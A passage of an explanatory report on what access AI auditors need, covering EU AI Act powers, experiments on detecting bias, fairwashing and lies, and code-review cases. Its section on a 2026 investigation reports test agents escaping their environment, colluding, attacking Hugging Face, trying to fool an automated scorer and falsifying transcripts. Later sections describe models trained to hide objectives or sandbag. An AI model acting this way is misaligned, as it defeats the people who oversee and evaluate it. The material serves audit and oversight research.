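The simplest rule is that auditors work on the provider's premises. The provider can also lend them laptops that cannot send files outside its network. Both methods keep the material in the building, but they make it easier for the provider to watch the audit. It may see which files the auditors open and which tests they run, and could prepare its answers or patch the model before they finish. To address this danger, the European Commission's rules allow it to require a provider to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's own evaluations.

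A clean room is a physical room or an isolated computer system where auditors can study secret material but take out only results that someone has checked. If the provider does the checking, it can hold back an embarrassing finding by calling it a secret.

A clean team is a small group of named outsiders who see everything and pass on only their conclusions. The Commission uses a similar arrangement when it accuses a provider of breaking the AI Act. The provider has a right to see the evidence, but the file may contain other companies' secrets, so the Commission normally shows the unredacted version only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. They may not be the provider's employees or pass the documents on, and the Commission can make them read some or all of the documents at its own offices. They must report it if they go to work for the provider or a competitor during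 the investigation or within three years of its end. These rules protect secrets from an accused company, but an audit firm could adopt most of them to protect the secrets of the company it audits.

A provider can also divide its secrets among auditors, so that one reads the training code, another examines the data and a third tests the model. No single auditor then learns all the secrets, but each may miss problems that involve more than one part of the system. For example, the auditor who reads the career-break filter may think it harmless, and only a colleague who has studied the data would know that it removes the explanation for many women's shorter work histories. At least one person therefore has to be free to combine the findings. Cryptography and special hardware can reduce how much the parties need to trust each other, but they don't remove that need.

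### Access powers in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives some official bodies a right to the access that private auditors have to negotiate for. Generally, officials start with documents and data, and must justify any request for code or weights.

The European Commission's *Article 74*, part of its online guide to the Act, sets out the powers of market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products on sale. Providers of high-risk systems must give them full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities' task requires. An authority can see source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has already exhausted the tests and checks based on data and documents or found them insufficient.

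Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified bodies that assess some high-risk systems also begin with documents and data. According to the European Commission, a notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests must run its own. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its parameters (weights). This access is subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets, according to the full wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Annex VII would not normally apply to our screening model, because the Act lets providers of hiring systems assess themselves.

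This order makes sense for a bias case, since paired CVs and training data are the natural places to start. But Article 74 mentions source code, not weights, so a national regulator that found the gap between men and women might have no clear right to search the model's activations for the cause.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models such as the chat model in our example, has broader powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office first requests information, and can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses can be fined. Under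 the Commission's July 2026 regulation, access may also extend to the weights, the machines that host the model, and everything the provider's employees can see.

Which regulator supervises a hiring tool depends on who built it. If our invented company sold a finished screening product based on its own model, the AI Office alone would supervise it, under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*. If another firm built the product on the company's model, a national authority would supervise it. If that authority could not get the information it needed about the model, it could ask the AI Office, which must supply, within 30 days, whatever the Office considers relevant.

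Only some of these kinds of access are usable at the end of 2026. Articles 74 and 92 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74* and *Article 92*. But the EU has postponed the duties for hiring systems and other stand-alone high-risk systems from that date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. Until then, a national authority would struggle to argue that it needs a hiring tool's source code to check requirements that do not yet bind the provider. The postponement does not create this problem for the AI Office when it seeks access to general-purpose models.

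The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. A company is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The company chooses these evaluators, whereas the Commission appoints its own experts under Article 92.

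### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and, in unusual detail, the terms they worked under. The investigators answered questions and did not judge OpenAI against a standard, so their work isn't an audit by the four-part definition, but an auditor would face the same problems of access.

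The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

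OpenAI also limited the period to 26 June–13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the affected system on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the reason for the start date was out of scope.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

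The investigators had generous outside-the-box access to records of the incident. They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they did not even have black-box access to the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

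These records were enough to establish much of what had happened. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small trials. To check for gaps in the evidence, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

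They could say this only because they had asked for more data. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back a third time and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI chose this larger set with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims then "shifted greatly" (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). Until that visit, they had mistaken the name of a leading agent for a phase of a project. If they had stopped after two days, they might have published a badly incomplete account in good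 faith.

The investigators could not establish why the main model behaved as it did, which would have required running it again under different instructions or studying its training. They also could not rule out that some agents had falsified their transcripts too well for anyone to notice.

Three people could not read all the evidence in six days, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents. OpenAI switched off safety filters that had obstructed this work and raised the usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The model still overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It also tended to adopt the point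 of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not exclude the possibility that it had misled them deliberately. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported the researchers' warning that relying on the model could weaken the investigation. A competitor's model might have given a more independent review, but OpenAI would have had to share its transcripts with the competitor.

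Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with inviting outsiders at all, but object that a company with so much at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The agents' unauthorised activity had begun in May and continued after 13 July, so the agreed period left out both its beginning and its end. OpenAI's own report covered more of this activity, but Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it omits the specific prompt the agents received. METR's investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

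METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent but admits a conflict of interest. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future. They write that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor who takes no fee can still want to be invited back, much as the auditors in Gujarat wanted further contracts. Cotra argued afterwards that outside investigation should not depend on companies volunteering for it.

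The AI Act might not have solved the problem. Under Article 92, the Commission can choose its own experts and ask for the same access that a provider's employees have. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI described the main model as a research model that it did not intend to release, so the Commission might have been able to demand access only to GPT-5.6 Sol.

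## How much access changes what an auditor finds

The debate over access has mostly been about principles. Several research teams have now tested how access affects auditors' findings by giving simulated auditors different amounts of it and checking how often they reach the right answer. The researchers must already know that answer, so most use small models they trained themselves or faults they planted.

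### Trading access for queries

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied three of an auditor's resources: access to the model, the number of queries, and computing power. In place of the auditor they used a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor is allowed to see and produces an answer, such as an estimate of how biased the model is.

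A neural network computes its output in steps called layers, each with its own activations. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added a measure of confidence, such as the raw score behind a yes-or-no answer. The researchers then gave the probe the activations of the hidden layers (those between input and output) one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. They measured computing power by the probe's size.

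In outline, their method has five steps:

1. Choose what the auditor has to find out and how to score the result.
2. Collect examples with known answers and set some aside for a final test.
3. Pick one combination of access, queries and computing power, train a probe with only those resources, and score it on the examples set aside.
4. Do the same for every other combination, trying several probe designs and keeping the best score for each.
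5. Draw level curves through the combinations that score equally well.

A level curve joins points of equal value, as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height. On a chart with the number of queries along the bottom and the depth of access up the side, a curve may slope from many queries and little access to few queries and deep access. An auditor can then make up for less of one with more of the other. If the curve is vertical, extra access makes no difference.

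The published curves somewhat overstate what an auditor could achieve. Each point is the best of 64 runs, picked by its score on the final test, and a real auditor could not pick the best run without knowing the answers. But a better method than a small probe might achieve more with the same resources.

### Fairness gaps

For their first task, Goyal and her co-authors trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into "yes" or "no". Each took five inputs, including which of two groups a person belonged to. The fairness gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes" answers. If the screening model puts forward 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the gap is 0.15. The researchers scored the probes by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one.

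Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Queries matter most here because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. If the auditor of the screening model runs the CVs of 50 men and 50 women, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish a 15-point gap from no gap. With 1,000 of each, it shrinks to about 4 points.

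The result for computing power is less useful because the probes had to learn from examples how to estimate a difference between averages, whereas a human auditor would subtract one average from the other. Some of the probes were also only one or two units wide.

More data helps an auditor only if the data are good. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models trained on real records. One predicted whether people released on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years. The other predicted whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. The researchers measured the racial gap in each model's predictions with good data, then made the data worse and measured the gap again.

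Small samples sometimes reversed the result. In one test, the parole model disadvantaged Black people by 7 percentage points, but it appeared to disadvantage white people instead in more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people and in 25 per cent of samples of 500. Such reversals were very unlikely when the model was strongly biased.

An organisation may leave columns out of a dataset to protect people's privacy. When the auditor ran such incomplete records through the health insurance model, the estimates became unreliable once two or three of the less important columns were missing, and strongly biased models looked fairer than they were. The organisation can avoid this problem by supplying predictions that the model made from the complete records.

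Synthetic data, artificial records that software generates to resemble real ones, gave the worst results. Whenever the real records showed a gap, the synthetic ones understated it. With data from PrivBayes, one of the four generators, the model appeared to treat groups equally whether or not it was biased. A provider that gave its auditor synthetic CVs to protect real applicants could therefore unintentionally hide the gap between men and women. Paired CVs are artificial too, but they do not need to represent the real applicants.

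Group totals protected privacy with much less damage to the audit's accuracy. The auditor received only the number of right and wrong predictions for each group, with random noise added to hide any one person's record. The conclusions were nearly always correct unless the sample was small or the noise very heavy. Zaccour and her co-authors give a real example without the noise. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such totals to compare how a childcare-benefit fraud algorithm treated men and women, and its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But totals reveal little about the cause of a gap between groups, and the auditor has to trust whoever calculated them.

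### Falsified answers

Audit manipulation, also called fairwashing, means giving the auditor answers that the real system would not give. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) argues that an auditor who sees only the outputs of an interface the provider controls cannot detect competent manipulation. The provider sees the queries and knows what the auditor is measuring. If the real answers would fail the test, the provider can change just enough of them to pass. Sending more queries doesn't help, because the auditor would only measure the false answers more precisely.

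The provider of the screening model would not have to change much. Let *r* be the true ratio of women's selection rate to men's, *m* the men's selection rate, and *γ* the share of rejected women whom the provider falsely reports as accepted. The auditor then sees a ratio of

*r*(1 − *γ*) + *γ*/*m*

With *r* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.5, this equals 0.7 + 1.3*γ*, which reaches 0.8 when *γ* is about 0.077. The model rejects 65 of every 100 women, and the provider would need to misreport only five of those rejections to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

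In the second task of their study, Goyal and colleagues tested whether deeper access would expose this kind of cheating. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The substitute input resembled the original and produced similar confidence but the opposite answer.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random falsified answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

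With outputs alone, the probes scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. This brings the average score to about 0.69, which is not reliable enough to accuse anyone, though it includes probes with very few queries. Going beyond about 100 queries per model made little difference. The researchers suggest that the layer nearest the input helps because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. That information could show that the model had read a different CV from the one the auditor sent.

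A less careful cheat was much easier to catch. When the simulated developer simply picked the most similar input with the opposite answer, the substitutes tended to be borderline cases with raw scores close to zero, so the raw score alone was enough to detect them almost perfectly. The access an auditor needs therefore depends on how carefully the provider cheats, which the auditor can't know in advance.

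The simulated developer reported the actual activations for the substitute input. A provider might invent activations too, though keeping false ones consistent across many layers would be harder. An auditor with the weights could compute the activations independently, but would still have to confirm that customers were using the same weights.

Garcia Bourrée and her co-authors recommend a less demanding check, comparing the audit interface with a source the provider does not control, such as the product that ordinary users see. They tested this by simulating a company whose model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 and gives women a favourable answer 0.24 times as often as men. To appear fair, the company had to falsify about 32 per cent of women's unfavourable answers. An auditor who compared 127 answers with the public version had a 70 per cent chance of detecting this.

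The two sources need not match perfectly. An audit interface might have a field for sex, while an ordinary CV has only a name. In the experiment, a rule that guessed sex from the last letter of French first names was right 94.2 per cent of the time. Wrong guesses make even an honest company's answers look inconsistent, so the auditor has to look for more inconsistencies than wrong guesses would explain. The auditor must also estimate the rule's error rate independently, because a company that supplied the figure could exaggerate it to hide falsified answers.

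The auditor could send the same CVs to the screening model through both the audit interface and the hotel chain's own account. This would reveal none of the provider's secrets, but it would work only if the provider could not recognise the auditor's CVs when they came from the hotel's account.

### Lies in a model's replies

In their third task, Goyal and her co-authors tried to detect lies by four large language models, using a public collection of transcripts called Liars' Bench. In these transcripts, a user asked whether a simple statement was true, and the model had separate instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A false answer counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and normally got that statement right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

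On average, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, the probes scored 0.98 using 3,000 transcripts and 0.92 using only 100. The latter is slightly better than the 0.90 they scored using 3,000 transcripts and output probabilities but no hidden layers. With the text alone, they scored 0.86.

A little access therefore seems to be worth more than thirty times as much data. But the average conceals large differences between the models:

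| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 |

Extra transcripts helped the auditor more than access to the hidden layer did for Mistral, and the two helped almost equally for Gemma. If Qwen is excluded, the extra transcripts helped slightly more on average. A regulator could not use these results to set a fixed amount of extra data that providers may offer in place of access.

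The probes also did badly on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. In one set of transcripts, the model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question from a user who stated harmful intentions. In another, it deliberately chose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question from such a user. In a third, it claimed to have the opposite of the character it normally describes. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones.

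On the multiple-choice lies, probes with hidden layers scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. Probes without hidden layers did somewhat better, at 0.57 and 0.56. Adding training transcripts also tended to make probes with hidden layers slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lie.

One likely reason is that the probes had learned to detect the instruction to deceive. The probes were not given the instruction, but the model had processed it, so it could leave traces in the activations. An auditor would mostly be looking for lies that nobody had asked for, such as a false explanation of a low score. The probes' score of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that activations would help an auditor catch such lies.

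### Hidden objectives and planted flaws

Sometimes an auditor does not know what to look for. In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and his co-authors trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in an auditing game succeeded. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not. This supports deeper access, but one team's failure is weak evidence, and the training data may have helped the other teams as much as the weights did. In another game that year, run by Jordan Taylor and co-authors, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

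Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison and got a different result. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator examined each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools were all black-box, and the best raised this to 58 per cent. On some of the easier models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but they lowered it slightly on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

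This does not show that a model's internals are of little use to an auditor. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model that often failed to use the good evidence it had. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools. Haiku also had no access to the training data, unlike the successful team that Goyal and her co-authors describe.

"Black-box" access also included more than ordinary chat. The best tools could make the model continue a piece of raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its reply with words the investigator chose. If a provider allows only normal conversation, the auditor's position is closer to the 35.5 per cent result.

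Black-box access works much better on simpler models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, such as making a known risk factor appear to protect patients. The AI model GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

In a separate test on two neural networks with no planted flaws, Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights as well as query access. Its description of the networks accounted for 95.1 per cent of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7 per cent from queries alone. But these networks have only 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, so an auditor can search them much more thoroughly than a chat model's inputs by changing one at a time.

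GPT-6 Astra also reported many false or trivial problems. Of the reports that the researchers could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of those described real but very small features of the models, while 15 per cent of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find at all. GPT-6 Astra listed more problems for models without a planted flaw than for models with one, an average of 17.3 per run against 10, so an auditor who published such a list unchecked would report flaws in sound models.

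### From experiments to real audits

Small classifiers are a good substitute for a commercial model when the result follows from simple reasoning. An auditor measures the gap between men's and women's scores from the model's outputs, and so needs many queries whether the model has five inputs or reads whole CVs. A provider that controls every answer can also falsify the answers, whatever the model's size.

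The detection scores are much less likely to carry over to an audit of one commercial chat model. The probes learned to recognise falsified answers by training on about 1,050 classifiers, with each answer labelled as honest or false, and the auditor of a single chat model has no comparable training data.

Planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the extra training they used to plant a behaviour may change only a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas ordinary training may spread a fault more widely. The planting method also made a large difference to the results. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more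 strongly not to confess.

Liu and Yang made the auditor's task easier still by using large flaws of three kinds and naming all three kinds in the instructions to GPT-6 Astra. Real auditors don't know what kind of flaw a model has, or whether it has one. GPT-6 Astra missed only one flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

Some natural faults, however, should be easier to find than the planted ones, because several of these experiments used models that researchers had trained to hide something. Nobody has trained the screening model to hide its treatment of women, and a simple test with paired CVs would reveal it.

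The experiments are therefore a better guide to which resources suit which question than to how often real audits would succeed. Goyal and her co-authors recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, instead of access alone. This would leave providers some room to negotiate. A provider could reasonably offer thousands of extra queries in place of its weights if the question is whether the screening model scores women lower, but the extra queries would not help an auditor who suspects that the provider is falsifying the answers.

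## Examining the code

Some faults in an AI product are in its ordinary software, and an auditor is unlikely to find them by running more queries or inspecting the model's weights. Finding them requires examining the provider's code. The DRCF counts this as part of a technical audit and mentions two methods: static analysis, in which a tool scans the code without running it, and detailed manual review by experts.

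### The code behind an AI product

A chat model depends on several bodies of code, and each raises a different question for the auditor.

| Code | What it does | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | Gathers text for training and discards some of it | What did the filters remove, and did this affect some groups more than others? |
| Training code | Adjusts the weights to fit the data | Does it follow the method that the provider describes? |
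| Reward code | Scores the model's answers during training | Which behaviour earned a high score? |
| Evaluation code | Runs the provider's internal tests | Did it leave out failures or change after a bad result? |
| Standing instructions | Precede every user's message | What do they tell the model to prefer or ignore? |
| Input and output filters | Block or alter text on its way in or out | What do they remove, and does anyone find out? |
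| Routing | Chooses which version of the model answers | Did real users get the version that the provider tested? |

Evaluation code is easy to neglect because customers never use it, but a script that skips every CV on which the model failed and averages the rest inflates the provider's internal results. The auditor should also review standing instructions, which are written in plain English, in the same way as code, because changing a sentence in them can affect applicants as much as changing a program.

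### Finding a filter that drops applications

Suppose the screening model treats men and women equally, but the system around it includes a check for forged qualifications. The check compares the surname on a CV with the surname on any attached certificate. If they differ, it drops the application before it reaches the model, and the recruiter never learns that the person applied. Many women who changed their surname when they married have certificates in their earlier name.

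Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the check drops 5 of the men and 120 of the women. The model puts forward 40 per cent of the remaining applications in each group, which comes to 198 men and 152 women. The selection rates are equal among the applications the model scored, but among everyone who applied they are 39.6 per cent for men and 30.4 per cent for women. The ratio between them is 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule.

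An auditor testing with paired CVs would miss this fault unless they happened to attach certificates in a different surname. The fault is in a few lines of the code, and there is no trace of it in the training data or the weights.

The auditor first lists every program, settings file and set of instructions that handles an application between the applicant's upload and the recruiter's screen. The provider can supply a list, but following one real application through the system may reveal programs missing from it. The auditor and provider also have to agree on what the audit covers. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) notes that people who discuss AI audits make different assumptions about whether to include external libraries, code the provider took from elsewhere. If the surname check came from such a library, an audit that excluded libraries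 would miss it.

The next step is to read the version history. Software teams normally keep a record of each change to their code, with its author, date and a short explanation. The auditor might learn that an engineer added the surname check in March after a client complained about forged diplomas, and that the provider had last tested for bias in January, with a favourable result. That result would apply only to the earlier version of the system. Since a company can alter its own records, the auditor should compare them with other evidence, such as emails or old backups.

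The auditor then rebuilds the software from its source. Programmers write source code as text, which build tools usually turn into the software that runs. The auditor can repeat this step on a clean machine and compare the result with the provider's software to find out whether the provider supplied the right code. Rebuilding the model would mean training it again, which is far too expensive for a large chat model and would rarely produce identical weights. The auditor can still run the training code briefly on a small sample to see whether it works as described.

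Nobody can read millions of lines of code closely, so auditors use the audit criteria to decide which parts to examine. For a rule about selection rates, the auditor looks for every point where an application can leave the system or where something changes its text or score. The surname check is one such point.

After reading the code, the auditor tests it. The auditor can, for example, submit pairs of applications that differ only in the surname on the certificate, count how many receive a score, then switch the check off and run the same applications again. The provider's own code can save a lot of time at this stage. Casper and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning, for which a developer may have spent weeks or months finding settings that work.

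Finally, the auditor checks which settings were in live use. A provider may switch the surname check on for some clients and off for others, and these settings are often stored outside the main code. The auditor needs the hotel chain's settings for the period in question and the logs showing how many applications the check dropped. Without them, the auditor knows that the check could exclude women but not whether it excluded any.

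### Does the source code settle what a system does?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair.

Examining the code is not sufficient, partly because experts miss things. Heartbleed, a security flaw that exposed much of the internet, came from a common programming error. It went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. Even the best commercial scanners failed to find it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they were designed to recognise. Deliberate faults can be harder to spot. Kroll and colleagues mention an annual contest in which programmers write code that looks harmless but does something malicious, such as miscounting votes.

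The same code can behave differently depending on where and when it runs. A line can have a different effect with a new version of a library, and some programs use the time of day to choose a random sample. Even a rejected applicant who fully understands the published code can't tell whether the company used it in her case.

Examining code also has a mathematical limit. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

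Rice's theorem matters less to auditors than it might seem, because it rules out a method that works for all programs, and an auditor has one particular system to examine. Kroll and colleagues note that engineers have used formal methods to ensure that guidance software for aircraft and rockets does not crash. A provider could likewise design its system so that every application provably ends in either a score or a recorded refusal. Most real code is large and untidy, and that is a bigger obstacle than the theorem.

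Reading the code makes each test more informative. If the code treats every surname mismatch the same way, the auditor can learn how it handles all of them by testing one.

The claim that disclosure is unnecessary holds only if the provider cooperates. A company can use cryptography to commit to a rule in advance and later prove that it followed it, without revealing the rule, but it has to design the system for this from the start. Such a proof also shows only that the company applied its rule consistently, which it could do with the surname check too.

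Kroll and colleagues are most convincing about machine learning. Training code specifies how a model learns, but not the rule it learns. Two providers could run identical code on different data, and only one of their models might mark applicants down for career breaks. An auditor who wants to know how a chat model judges CVs therefore needs the weights, the data and a way to run the model. The rest of the code is still important, because a filter written by an engineer can exclude people from a job as effectively as a biased model can.

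### Huawei's code in Britain

Britain spent years reviewing the code of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, the centre opened in 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the government, to examine equipment for British networks. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the centre's security-cleared staff worked independently of headquarters. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, chaired the oversight board, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked the centre's independence every year.

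In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators. But the HCSEC Oversight Board could not be confident that British networks were running the code the centre had read. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its outdated tools could produce different software from the same source. The centre had a repeatable build for one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version.

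Even so, reading the code was useful. The software for one 4G base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, the encryption library that had contained the Heartbleed bug. A later release had only six full copies but still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe versions of the functions that copy data in memory. In places, the code redefined a function with a safe name so that it called the unsafe version. A reviewer who searched the source for unsafe names would have missed this. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

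The NCSC used a good technique to check Huawei's account of its work. At a meeting in Shanghai, Huawei described how it managed software components and offered some evidence that staff followed the process. The NCSC then chose OpenSSL as a test case and had engineers search Huawei's live development database for it. They found that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones with known flaws.

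By the end of 2019 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had matched source code to software for eight builds, but the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) called this "a bespoke project" that Huawei might not continue. The centre also had to examine five versions of the company's 5G base station because Britain's four operators did not all use the same one. The centre found many faults in a decade of code review, but this did not change how Huawei wrote code. During 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported, yet the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

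An AI provider that updates its product every week could give an auditor even more versions to examine. But the NCSC regarded a traceable build as a normal by-product of modern software engineering. If a provider cannot show which source code produced its software, the auditor should report that as a weakness in itself.

### New York's DNA software

The disappearing applications in the hiring example have a close parallel in criminal justice. New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret samples containing several people's DNA. The crime laboratory used it in about 1,350 cases over roughly five and a half years, according to Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017). For years the medical examiner's office refused to let defence experts review the code, even under a protective order. A federal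 judge ordered the office to allow a review in 2016.

FST calculated a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the defendant contributed to the sample, divided by the probability if the defendant did not. A ratio above 1 suggests that the defendant contributed, and a ratio below 1 suggests the opposite. The program calculated a ratio for each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplied the ratios together.

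According to *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, defence expert Nathan Adams carried out the first review of the FST source code and found a hidden function. The function ignored a locus if the frequencies of the genetic variants found there added up to more than a set limit in any of four population groups. Buckleton and Curran (2020) give the limit as 0.97 in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*.

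Suppose 14 loci give a combined ratio of 50 and the fifteenth gives 0.1. The result for all 15 is 5, which the laboratory would have called "limited" support for the prosecution. If the program drops the fifteenth locus, the result is 50, or "moderate" support.

*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) measured the function's effect by running FST with and without it on 439 DNA mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. The function dropped data from 104 of the mixtures, or 24 per cent. In 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed DNA, it changed the verbal description of the result 36 times. The researchers also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed, and found that the function often discarded evidence in those people's favour.

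The timing of the change was as damaging as the function. New York's forensic science commission had approved FST based on the validation study. The laboratory started using the program in April 2011, withdrew it almost immediately, and brought back a modified version in June without telling the commission. An official later swore that the change had not affected the program's methodology and so did not need approval. That claim is hard to accept because the change affected almost a quarter of the test mixtures.

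Matthews and colleagues found no sign that anyone meant to harm defendants, and blamed a sloppy repair. Their team included Adams and two lawyers from the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants, so they had an interest in the outcome. But the judge unsealed the code and ProPublica published it, so others can repeat the test. The medical examiner's office continued to defend the science behind FST.

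The researchers found the function by reading the code, but they had to run the program to learn how much it mattered. The earlier code was not public, so they had to imitate the original version by switching the function off.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

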